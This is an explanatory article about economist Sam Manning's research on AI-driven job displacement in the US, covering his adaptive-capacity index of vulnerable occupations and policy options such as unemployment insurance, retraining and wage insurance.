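# Sam Manning on policy responses to AI-driven labor disruption

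## Why Manning wants policy prepared before job losses appear

Sam Manning is an economics researcher who studies how artificial intelligence affects jobs and pay in the United States and how government should respond. He is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. His GovAI staff profile, *Sam Manning*, lists earlier research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and work on a randomized trial of guaranteed income, which gives people regular cash payments with no work requirement or spending restrictions. He co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article "GPTs are GPTs" with Tyna Eloundou, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. It examines how much of the work in each American occupation large language models could speed up.

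The four measured AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could substantially help with. They counted a task as exposed if a system like ChatGPT could double the productivity of the person doing it. High exposure does not necessarily lead to job loss, since a lawyer whose research goes twice as fast may take on more clients. Displacement here means losing a job involuntarily because AI has reduced the need for the worker's labor.

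Two American programs for people who lose their jobs come up often in this debate. Unemployment insurance (UI), which the states run with the federal government, temporarily replaces part of the wages of eligible workers who lose a job through no fault of their own, whatever caused the layoff. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave retraining, income support and other help only to workers who lost jobs to foreign trade.

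Manning thinks the government should get ready before AI causes large job losses. His reasons come from several pieces he wrote between 2024 and 2026, and together they run roughly like this:

1. AI could displace many workers, quickly.
2. Nobody can yet predict when, or which workers.
3. Help that government designs only after the losses appear may come too late.
4. Overreacting to losses that never come would waste resources.

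If all four hold, the sensible course is to watch closely and build programs that can grow. Manning (2025) proposed this strategy in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, which he submitted in his own name, not GovAI's, in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Monitoring would involve better data on which firms use AI, whom they hire and where workers go next. To build the capacity to adapt, he proposed widening access to AI tools and AI education, and exploring an assistance program, modeled partly on TAA, that could expand with need. He also wanted a standing group of industry leaders, agency heads and academics to plan for several scenarios. The group would choose the metrics of disruption beforehand and prepare a response to each scenario, so that agencies would not have to start from nothing in a crisis.

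He also gave a political reason. In January 2025, 32 percent of surveyed Americans were worried that a machine would eventually take over their job. Manning argued that AI progress depends on broad public support, so protecting workers also helps protect American leadership in AI.

### How fast displacement could come

Manning's case for speed rests largely on forecasts. In the March 2025 response, Manning cited AI developers who expected agents capable of replacing cognitive workers within two to three years. Eight months earlier, in the Brookings Institution commentary *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, Manning (2024) cited a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The researchers estimated a 10 percent chance that machines could fully automate every human occupation by 2037, and a more than 50 percent chance that they could do so within the next century.

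Manning allowed that AI developers' predictions might be hype, since they have products to sell. But he also argued that the historical record may not be reassuring. Past machines took over some tasks, and people moved into new ones. The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that would do all cognitive work, including tasks nobody has invented yet. If they succeed, people could no longer rely on moving into new tasks.

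Others have since made the same case more forcefully. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and doubts that new jobs would fully make up for the losses. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a public call to prepare, announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warn of a transformation larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution. Their warning is still a forecast, but it is harder to dismiss as marketing because most of them have no AI system to sell.

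Manning has sounded much calmer. He told Route Fifty in *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) that fully integrating technologies like AI takes "on the order of multiple decades", because institutions change slowly and workers need time to learn when a new tool is reliable. Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at Carnegie, divides people in the debate into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. Manning's remark would put him among the patient, though his policy writing takes the concerns of the alarmed seriously.

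The two positions can be at least partly reconciled. Manning was talking about how long an economy takes to get the full benefit of a technology, and a company can stop hiring clerks long before it has reorganized around AI. But if job losses also took decades to build up, Congress could see the first wave, design a program and have it running before most of the damage. The case for preparing early therefore depends on a real chance, but not a certainty, that job losses will come faster.

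### Why nobody can say which workers

Manning bases his claim that forecasts are unreliable partly on his own analysis. In *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* (2024), he reviewed the two main methods researchers use to anticipate AI's effect on jobs and argued that neither can directly predict wages or employment. One of them is the exposure score he had helped develop.

Researchers produce exposure scores by taking written descriptions of tasks, usually from a US government database, and using expert judgment or a scoring rubric to rate whether AI would help with each. This takes little enough work that they can cover the whole economy and show, for example, that secretaries are more exposed than roofers. But the scores don't require anyone to observe an AI system doing the work, and different studies have produced conflicting scores, so some must be substantially wrong. Recent studies consistently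 find that better-paid work in the US is more exposed, and data on which industries adopt AI fit that pattern.

The other method is to run an experiment, for example by giving an AI system to a random half of a group of workers and comparing the two halves. In one trial, people using AI for professional writing tasks took 40 percent less time and produced work of 18 percent higher quality. In another, programmers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished a task in 55.8 percent less time. These results are measured rather than guessed, but experiments are expensive and each covers only a few tasks.

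Manning's copy-editor example shows why even a perfect measurement of productivity would not be enough to predict earnings or employment. A copy editor who works faster with AI can finish more assignments and earn more. But other copy editors also work faster, so the supply of editing grows and the fee per assignment may fall. As an illustration, if each editor's output doubles, an editor earns more only if the fee falls by less than half. If lower fees lead publishers to order 50 percent more editing, the work needs only three quarters as many editors (1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75). Publishers would have to order twice as much editing for every editor to keep a full workload. Exposure scores and productivity trials don't measure that demand.

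He lists four other gaps. Firms may be slow to adopt AI because they have to train staff, change their processes or buy equipment. Jobs are also more than bundles of separate tasks, so a system that can do most of the listed tasks may still be unable to replace the person. For both reasons, a high score can overstate the danger. The other two gaps can make a score understate it. AI keeps improving, so scores become outdated. The exposure estimates in Manning's 2024 commentary, for example, assumed something like GPT-4. A technology can also remove the need for a task without performing it. A lamplighter's tasks would have scored low on exposure to electricity, because electric light did not help anyone light gas lamps faster, but the job still disappeared.

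Manning still wanted to improve predictions, and he suggested much larger trials, tests of AI systems directly on work tasks, and models that include demand. Because AI companies often release systems in stages, he also wanted researchers to compare firms that get access early with firms that wait.

If exposure scores cannot identify who will lose work, they are a weak basis for deciding whom to help, yet Manning's later research uses them. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) avoid part of this problem by asking which exposed workers would cope worst *if* they lost their jobs, a question that can be answered without knowing whether the losses will come.

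### Whether preparing early would help

Being unable to predict AI's effects on jobs is a reason to prepare now only if waiting would do harm. In the 2024 post, Manning argued that without foresight policymakers could end up scrambling, and that a purely reactive approach would work especially badly if the effects came unusually fast. Mittal and Manning raise the same worry in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 GovAI brief, where they ask whether the pilots, grants and tax credits in recent bills could grow quickly enough if AI hit harder or sooner than past technologies did.

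But Manning concedes in a footnote to his 2024 post that it is unclear how well policymakers could use extra time. The effects of automation are mixed, every economic policy trades uncertain costs against uncertain benefits, and politics limits what anyone can do, so more foresight might not lead to better decisions.

That is a serious concession, because a large monitoring effort would achieve little if it produced only I-told-you-so reports. The problem is greatest for plans that depend on officials reading a forecast correctly and then acting on it. Support with rules already in law is less affected, because it can pay out when workers lose their jobs even if nobody predicted the losses. Congress would still have to pass those rules, and Manning's point about politics applies to that too.

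A sceptic can further argue that the programs already exist. UI spending rises automatically when layoffs rise, and a laid-off bookkeeper needs to pay rent whether software or a recession caused the layoff. The sceptic can also cite Palagashvili's 2026 US Senate testimony that firms reporting effects on tasks use AI far more often to augment workers than to replace what they do. And intervention can do harm, because longer benefits can slow the return to work and a retraining grant can send people into the next occupation that AI takes over.

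Manning partly agrees with this sceptic. He wants to build on the existing unemployment insurance program, but he doesn't think it is good enough as it stands. In the Route Fifty interview he suggested making it more generous and longer lasting, and the June 2026 brief also calls for strengthening it. Mittal and Manning say that overreacting to fears of job loss could misallocate resources, while underpreparing could leave workers without support. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which Manning's profile lists among his publications, warns that shortages of skilled workers could also slow AI adoption and hold back growth.

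This puts Manning somewhere in the middle of the policy debate. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention, which is close to his view. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* is more impatient, arguing that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Manning's plan costs little if the disruption never arrives, but much of the help doesn't start until the data look bad.

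### From sharing the gains to protecting the displaced

In the 2024 Brookings commentary on inequality, Manning worried first about who would gain from AI, rather than about job loss. Exposure to productivity gains peaked in occupations paying around $90,000 a year, so he expected well-paid people who work at computers to benefit first, and people in farming, skilled trades and in-person services to miss out. He recommended teaching AI literacy to a much wider group of workers and sharing the productivity gains more evenly.

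Manning put displacement second, as something that might follow when AI systems improved. He cited a study of customer support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by much more for novices. He pointed out that once the AI could handle most inquiries alone, novices might be the first to lose their jobs, though many readers had taken such results as good news for less skilled workers. He already wanted transition assistance and stronger safety nets for displaced workers who had other vulnerabilities.

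Manning's emphasis has shifted since the March 2025 response, which included AI literacy as one item in a plan mostly about disruption. By January 2026, he and Aguirre were counting the workers with the least means to recover from a layoff. The June 2026 brief recommends better measurement, stronger unemployment insurance, policies that can scale, and planning for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market, but AI literacy is not among its recommendations.

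### The labor market in late 2026

Mass layoffs from AI have not appeared in the national figures, but hiring has weakened, especially of young people in office jobs. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen matched AI exposure scores to records from ADP, a large payroll processor, and found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, described this as some of the earliest large-scale evidence consistent with a disproportionate effect on entry-level workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, however, describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

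The newest figures come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labor markets. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

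The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom, rather than AI, may explain part of the gap. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable than the 1.5 million figure, which depends on extending an old trend line through the pandemic, but the fall alone doesn't show what caused it. A comparison between industries is better evidence of AI's effect. Where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it barely changed. Even this difference could reflect pandemic overhiring, if the industries that use the most AI are also the ones that overhired.

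RAISE US also has a stake in the issue. It was co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, who has called AI-driven mass unemployment a potential crisis. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training. This is a reason to read the report's framing with some care, but the accuracy of the employment counts does not depend on the group's interests.

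The pattern doesn't fit Manning's argument neatly, since it suggests some disruption but not the fast wave of layoffs he wants to guard against. His monitoring plan would probably catch it, because in March 2025 he asked for data on hiring as well as job separations in the most vulnerable occupations. But a graduate who never gets a first office job has not been displaced in the usual sense, and generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, which goes to people who have lost a job. An assistance program modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance would also leave out such graduates unless it were designed differently.

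## Which workers would find job loss hardest

An assistance program that cannot cover everyone needs a rule for choosing whom to cover. Manning and Tomás Aguirre, a research assistant at GovAI, developed a possible basis for one in their January 2026 paper, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They score each occupation on adaptive capacity, its workers' ability to move to new work with little loss if they are displaced. They call an occupation vulnerable if it combines high AI exposure with low adaptive capacity.

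Neither measure estimates how likely anyone is to lose a job. Web designers have a higher exposure score than secretaries (68 percent versus 59 percent), but a web designer who lost a job would probably recover faster, because web designers tend to have more savings and skills that more employers want. The measures also leave out some of the harm of job loss, such as losing the sense of identity that many people get from their work.

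### Savings, skills, location and age

Manning and Aguirre chose four characteristics that earlier research had linked to how well people recover from a layoff.

Savings are measured as net liquid wealth, which is everything a person owns except home, business and vehicle equity, minus unsecured debt. This is roughly the money available to pay the rent during a job search. Andersen and colleagues found that Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30 percent of the lost income, and that liquid balances provided half of their self-insurance. There is much less evidence that savings lead to a better next job. Card, Chetty and Weber found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer but did not noticeably raise their later wages.

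Skill transferability measures how closely the skills used in one occupation match those used in others. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston found that workers whose transferability was 10 percentage points higher had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller after displacement.

Local job density is the number of jobs of all kinds per square mile in the areas where an occupation's workers are. In Sweden, Athey and colleagues found that population density was among the best predictors of how much a worker's earnings would fall after a job loss, with much larger losses in sparsely populated areas.

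The last component is the share of an occupation's workers who are 55 or older, and a higher share lowers the score. Farber found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be back in work than those aged 35 to 44.

### How the index works

The transferability score is the only component with a complicated formula. For an occupation *i*, it is

T(i) = Σ [E(j) × s(i,j) × (1 + g(j))] ÷ Σ [E(j) × (1 + g(j))]

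Here E(j) is the number of workers in occupation *j*, s(i,j) is the similarity between the skills and activities of occupations *i* and *j*, and g(j) is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for occupation *j* between 2024 and 2034. The sums run over all possible destination occupations. T is an average similarity that gives more weight to large and growing occupations.

Suppose a billing clerk could move into only two occupations, each with 100,000 workers. One is very similar to billing (0.9) but will shrink by 20 percent, and the other is less similar (0.5) but will grow by 20 percent. The clerk's score is

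(100,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 100,000 × 0.5 × 1.2) ÷ (100,000 × 0.8 + 100,000 × 1.2) = 132,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.66

Without the growth projections it would be 0.70. The clerk loses a little because the best-matching jobs are disappearing.

Manning and Aguirre then combine the four components as follows:

1. They cap extreme values, moving anything below the 1st percentile or above the 99th to that percentile, so that one very unusual occupation cannot distort the scale.
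2. They convert each component into a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. This puts dollars, ages and densities on one scale. They reverse the sign for age.
3. They average the four Z-scores, giving each the same weight.
4. They rank occupations by that average, weighting by employment, to get a score from 0 to 1.

For example, an invented occupation might be 1 standard deviation below average on wealth, 0.5 below on transferability and 0.3 below on density, with a share of older workers 0.6 above average. Its mean is (−1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.6) ÷ 4 = −0.6. If 20 percent of workers are in occupations with a lower mean, the occupation scores 0.20.

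The index is purely relative because it is based on rankings, so a quarter of the workforce is always in the bottom quarter, however much everyone's prospects improve or worsen.

### Six million workers, mostly women in office jobs

The index covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the US workforce. Adaptive capacity and AI exposure are positively correlated (0.502), so people in highly exposed jobs tend to be better placed to find new ones. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million (71 percent) are in occupations with above-median capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about half would be.

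Another 6.1 million workers, 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, form the vulnerable group, whose occupations are in the top quarter for exposure and the bottom quarter for capacity. That share is smaller than the roughly 6 percent expected if exposure and capacity were unrelated. The other 4.5 million highly exposed workers fall between the two groups in capacity.

Much of the good news comes from exposed workers' savings. Exposure to AI has a correlation of 0.59 with liquid wealth and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Savings help people get through a job search more than they help them find a good job, so the finding is stronger evidence that exposed professionals could afford to be out of work for a while than that they would find equally good jobs.

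In their companion article for Brookings, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (2026), Manning, Aguirre and colleagues add that about 86 percent of the vulnerable group are women. Most are secretaries or clerks. Allison Elias, who studies the history of office work at the University of Virginia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*See which jobs are most threatened by AI*, 2026) that secretaries often hoped new technology would free them for higher-level work, but employers often expected them to do more for the same pay or less. Elias thinks these workers will have little say over how their employers use AI and few good alternatives if they leave.

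The vulnerable group is spread fairly evenly across the country. It averages 3.9 percent of workers across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, with a range of 2.4 to 6.9 percent, and nine in ten areas are between 3.1 and 5.2 percent. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, because universities and state governments employ many clerical workers. Shares are low in San Jose (2.9 percent) and Seattle (3.1 percent), though big cities have the largest numbers of vulnerable workers because they have more workers overall.

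This differs from the loss of manufacturing jobs to trade, which devastated particular towns. The even spread is somewhat encouraging, according to the review of AI research from Brookings, since people who lose clerical jobs might still find other work nearby. It also means that a program for a few hard-hit regions would miss most of the vulnerable group.

Manning and Aguirre give each occupation one national score for adaptive capacity, so a secretary in Laramie scores the same as one in Manhattan, even though job density is part of the index. The map therefore shows where vulnerable occupations are common, but not where a particular secretary would have the most trouble finding work.

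### How much depends on the cutoff

Some of the ten occupations that make up the 6.1 million are very large and close to the 25th percentile. Some occupations just above it look about as vulnerable. The table shows seven occupations from both sides of that percentile, all in the top quarter for exposure.

| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers | In vulnerable group? | Chart score |
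|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million | Yes | 0.71 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million | Yes | 0.62 |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 | Yes | 0.69 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53 | 24 | 469,000 | Yes | 0.63 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 | No | 0.76 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 | No | 0.64 |
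| Legal secretaries | 75 | 37 | 155,000 | No | 0.69 |

Office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance agents account for 3.8 million of the 6.1 million workers in the vulnerable group, and all three occupations are within three points of the 25th percentile cutoff. A cutoff at the 20th percentile would shrink the group to 2.3 million, and one just above the 30th would expand it to 7.4 million. A quartile is a normal choice, and Manning and Aguirre don't claim that anything special happens at the 25th percentile, but the 6.1 million figure depends heavily on the cutoff. Even the Brookings article lists receptionists among the largest exposed occupations with low capacity, though they are not part of the 6.1 million.

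The last column is the square root of (1 − adaptive capacity) × exposure, a formula Manning and Aguirre use to shade the dots on a chart. For interpreters, this is √(0.71 × 0.82), or about 0.76. For secretaries, it is √(0.86 × 0.59), or about 0.71. By this score, interpreters are more vulnerable than any of the ten occupations in the official group, and receptionists are slightly more vulnerable than office clerks.

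A cutoff treats an occupation at 50 percent exposure the same as one at 82 percent, while the chart score gives extra weight to very high exposure. That extra weight makes sense if layoffs become steadily more likely as exposure rises, but nobody has established that they do. According to the Brookings review, several clerical occupations also rank high on potential exposure but low on current AI use. So there is no strong reason either to prefer the chart score or to tell interpreters they are safe.

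### Why another abstract says 3.3 million

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* also appears in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research's page for that version puts the vulnerable group at only 3.3 million workers, or 2.5 percent of the workforce studied, from 300 occupations.

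The 6.1 million figure is probably the later one, even though the book looks like the more final publication. The smaller figure also appears in the abstract on an NBER page whose web address contains an earlier title for the paper, which suggests the abstract is left over from a draft. Manning and Aguirre presented a draft at a workshop in September 2025, and in the January text they thank the participants for their comments.

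The extra 56 occupations cannot easily explain the whole increase, because the vulnerable group grew by 2.8 million workers between the two versions, while the most exposed quarter grew by only 2.4 million, from 34.7 million to 37.1 million. Some occupations probably crossed one of the cutoffs that define the vulnerable group. Office clerks, at the 22nd percentile, number 2.5 million, so a change in that one occupation's classification could account for most of the increase. The older abstract also gives no cutoff for "low adaptive capacity", so the definition may have changed too.

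Papanikolaou (2025), *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a response to the September draft, also suggests that the findings changed between that draft and the January paper. Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, describes the vulnerable workers as concentrated in customer service as well as clerical and administrative jobs. The January paper does not include customer service representatives in the vulnerable group.

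The general pattern is much more stable. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability*, a June 2026 replication, replaced the commercial data on job density with public data and covered 388 occupations. It found a correlation of 0.474 between exposure and capacity, close to the original 0.502. Manning and Aguirre also report that clerical workers remain the most vulnerable under most other versions of the index. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that results for individual occupations are more sensitive to the method. It is therefore fairly safe to say that several million clerical workers are both exposed and poorly placed to recover. The exact figure of 6.1 million is less certain, and so is the finding that medical secretaries belong in the group and receptionists don't.

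### Using the index to direct help

In the Brookings article, Manning and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use adaptive capacity to decide where to collect more data, how to spend money on workforce adjustment, and who should qualify for transition programs. Manning similarly recommended in March 2025 that the government have the Department of Labor explore targeted support for workers in high-risk occupations. He used an early version of the index in that proposal to map vulnerable workers.

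These uses need different levels of accuracy. A statistical agency that wrongly includes receptionists in a survey of vulnerable workers wastes some interviews, and one that wrongly leaves them out can add them the next year. Dividing money among regions requires more accuracy, though the narrow geographic spread limits how wrong a formula could be. Eligibility is the hardest case because a hospital could lay off a medical secretary and a receptionist from the same front desk, and a strict cutoff would help only one of them.

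There is still a reasonable case for using occupation. A government can write a list of occupations into its rules before any layoffs, and an agency can check someone's former job much faster than their savings. But workers within an occupation vary a lot. The Brookings article contrasts a 30-year-old computer network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Network architects are at the 99th percentile for adaptive capacity, so an occupational test would exclude both. A program could avoid some of these mistakes by using the applicant's age and location, which are easy to verify.

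The equal weights are also hard to defend except as a simple starting point. They imply that a standard deviation of savings matters as much as a standard deviation of job density, which nobody has shown. Papanikolaou recommends weighting each factor by evidence of how much it protects displaced workers. He also suggests testing a version that includes home equity, because many families hold most of their savings in their house. Manning and Aguirre agree that the components may matter unequally and say they chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency.

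Age is probably the most debatable component. Manning and Aguirre cite Kogan and colleagues, who found that technologies that complement labor hurt the earnings of older workers but not younger ones. Papanikolaou, who co-wrote that study, points out that it found no systematic relationship with age for technologies that replace labor. Replacement matters most for AI layoffs, so the study supports the age penalty less than it first appears to, though Farber's finding on reemployment still supports the penalty.

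The baseline index also treats a young workforce as an advantage and does not capture the difficulties of people starting out. Kletzer and Fairlie found that young displaced men initially lost 18.3 percent of their earnings and were still 9.1 percent behind after five years. People who graduate during recessions can also earn less for years. Papanikolaou notes that future earnings make up most of young workers' wealth, so damage to their careers can be especially costly. Manning and Aguirre tested versions that include the share of workers under 25, but those still describe people who already have jobs. Web designers score at the 100th percentile, but that score does not cover graduates who cannot get hired as web designers. This is a large gap if AI mainly leads firms to hire fewer beginners rather than lay people off.

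The evidence behind the index comes mostly from isolated layoffs, in which one plant closes while similar employers keep hiring, and this is the most serious problem for Manning's wider argument. Manning and colleagues say the index may be most informative in such cases, and that the number of available jobs may matter more than workers' characteristics if AI affects related occupations at the same time. A payroll clerk's skills transfer best to other clerical jobs, which are also exposed to AI. If many clerical workers moved into child care instead, they could make jobs there harder to find, even though AI exposure in child care is low.

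The transferability formula cannot measure a general shortage of jobs. If both destination occupations in the billing clerk example shrink by half, the number of jobs falls to 100,000, but the clerk's score rises from 0.66 to 0.70 because the better match is no longer shrinking faster than the other. Manning wants policy ready in case displacement is fast and widespread, but his measure of who needs help would be least reliable then. High scores might also mean little if AI made the same skills redundant in many professions.

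Telephone operators are a useful precedent because automation eliminated almost the whole occupation. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that operators who lost their jobs were far more likely than their peers to never work again or to take lower-paid work. Young women entering the labor market did better, because many new restaurant and secretarial jobs opened within a few years.

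## What help displaced workers should get

Manning has written far more about which workers would need help than about what help they should get. Most of the evidence on which kinds of help are effective comes from other researchers, and the best of it is about people who lost jobs to foreign trade.

### Unemployment insurance

A worker who loses a job applies to their state, which checks how much they earned over roughly the past year and why the job ended. The state then pays part of their old wage each week, up to a maximum, while they look for work. Payroll taxes cover most of the cost. States set their own benefit levels and time limits within federal rules.

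In GovAI's June 2026 brief, Mittal and Manning called for strengthening this system. Manning has also suggested larger, longer-lasting benefits. Other researchers have documented the system's gaps in more detail.

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. The joint federal-state Extended Benefits program adds 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Its triggers have worked so poorly that Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times.

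Those triggers could also miss job losses from AI, because the clerical workers Manning worries about are spread across the country and make up only about 3.9 percent of workers in an average urban area. If a quarter of them lost their jobs at once, local unemployment would rise by about one percentage point (0.25 × 3.9), which might not be enough to trigger the extra weeks. A laid-off secretary could then be looking for work in a shrinking occupation with no more weeks of benefits than anyone else.

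The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits. Equitable Growth blames confusing rules and complicated applications. Larger benefits might persuade some people to apply, but simpler forms would probably persuade more.

Weekly caps mean the program replaces a smaller share of pay for higher earners. Florida has long capped payments at $275 a week. A secretary who earned $40,000 a year would get about 36 percent of the old wage, and a web designer who earned $90,000 would get about 16 percent. Over Florida's 12 weeks, either would collect at most $3,300. The designer probably has more savings, but a mortgage that takes a third of a $90,000 salary costs more than twice the weekly benefit.

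People who haven't found a first job, the group behind the Burning Glass shortfall, usually get no unemployment benefits because they have no earnings record. The rules exclude almost all entry-level workers. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* notes that about 1.2 million Americans earned a bachelor's degree in 2024. One proposed remedy is a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for regular benefits. Manning does not appear to have taken a position on it.

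Congress has widened eligibility for unemployment benefits before. In 2020 it temporarily covered self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent. But the share was 90 percent in California and only 25 percent in Florida, so how many people a federal expansion reaches can still depend heavily on how each state runs its program.

The usual argument against more generous benefits is that they give people less reason to take a job. Equitable Growth cites research on California from 2000 to 2020 that found little of this effect, and other research in which longer benefits led to better job matches. But the evidence on job matches is mixed, since the Austrian severance pay study that Manning and Aguirre cite found no noticeable gain in later wages. Longer benefits are therefore easier to justify as a way to help people pay the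 rent during a long search than as a way to help them find a better job.

### Retraining

Workers whose occupations are disappearing need more than money and time, and retraining is the obvious next step. The main federal law on retraining, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, sends grants to states, which coordinate the spending with local agencies. In August 2025 the Labor Department encouraged, but did not require, them to spend some of this money on AI skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*. The department has also set out federal plans to fund rapid retraining for people displaced by AI.

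Mittal and Manning say that the retraining pilots, grants and employer tax credits in recent bills might not expand quickly enough, though they do not say that retraining fails. A pilot helps a small group while researchers wait for results. A grant program ends when its appropriation runs out. A tax credit works only if employers want to train people, and a company that is replacing its billing clerks has little reason to prepare them for jobs at another company.

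Some of the best evidence for retraining comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combined training with extended unemployment benefits. Groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether they had lost their jobs because of trade. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and the department assigned cases to them more or less at random. Hyman (2022), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used this as a natural experiment. If two similar groups of workers apply and only one draws a lenient investigator, the difference in their later earnings is a good estimate of the program's effect.

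Hyman used census records on about 300,000 workers and found that approved workers had earned roughly $50,000 more in total after ten years. They earned more when they worked, and more of them stayed in the labor force. But their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The method measures the effect only on borderline cases, which one investigator would approve and another would deny. Workers with clear-cut cases could have gained more or less.

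This was a surprise because earlier evidence was discouraging. A large 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants were still earning less four years after losing their jobs. Hyman's design is more convincing because matching people on their records cannot remove every difference between those who enter a program and those who don't. His longer follow-up also matters, since people earn little while in class.

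Even so, one good result doesn't mean the next training program will work. In the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, accepts the new findings but says the dozens of federal labor programs have a mixed record, with more failures than successes. He points out that workers who got the training were also much more likely to move to a new area, so researchers still don't know exactly why it helped. If moving explains much of the gain, training might help less for a clerk who stays in the same town.

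Raderman wants Congress to fund many kinds of training and shift money toward whatever works. He worries that Congress will instead lock funds into one field, such as health care, before anyone knows where the jobs will be. His advice fits Manning's emphasis on uncertainty, but evaluations take years, so a system that moves money only after careful trials would have trouble keeping up with the fast disruption Mittal and Manning have in mind.

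### Adjustment assistance and wage insurance

In March 2025, Manning wanted the Labor Department to explore "automation adjustment assistance", a program that would target workers in high-risk occupations and expand as data on automation and job transitions showed a need. It would borrow "certain aspects" of TAA, but he didn't say which ones. The proposal is one short paragraph and doesn't specify a benefit, budget or eligibility test, so it is better read as a request for design work than as a finished plan.

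By then, the Labor Department had already stopped certifying new groups of workers for TAA, though those already certified could keep receiving benefits. The program dated from the Kennedy administration, and its authorization ended on June 30, 2022, as the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, reported that September. Congress does not appear to have revived it since.

In a footnote, Manning cites Hyman's study of retraining under TAA and another study of a smaller part of the program, wage insurance for older workers. In its usual form, wage insurance paid workers aged 50 and older half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Workers were eligible only if their new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

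Suppose a 52-year-old billing clerk loses a $48,000 job and is offered one that pays $38,000. Wage insurance that covers half the gap would add $5,000 a year, bringing the clerk's income to $43,000 for two years. After that, the clerk would earn $38,000 unless the pay had risen. The insurance payments start only when the clerk returns to work, whereas unemployment benefits stop at that point.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, linked TAA petitions to census records on workers and employers, then compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the age limit is probably due to the insurance. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years after a layoff, and they earned more in total over the long run, largely because they spent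 less time out of work.

The program also paid for itself, even under the researchers' conservative assumptions. Workers drew fewer other benefits and paid taxes on their higher earnings, according to the summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. This unusually good result for a labor program makes wage insurance the part of TAA most worth copying.

The study compares workers around the age of 50, so it provides little evidence of how a 30-year-old would respond. It also measures what happened when only a limited number of workers had the insurance. If AI displaced millions at once, subsidized workers might take jobs that others would have filled, and total employment would rise by less than the study implies. The gross cost for the 6.1 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group would be at most $61 billion, if all of them lost their jobs and drew the full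 $10,000.

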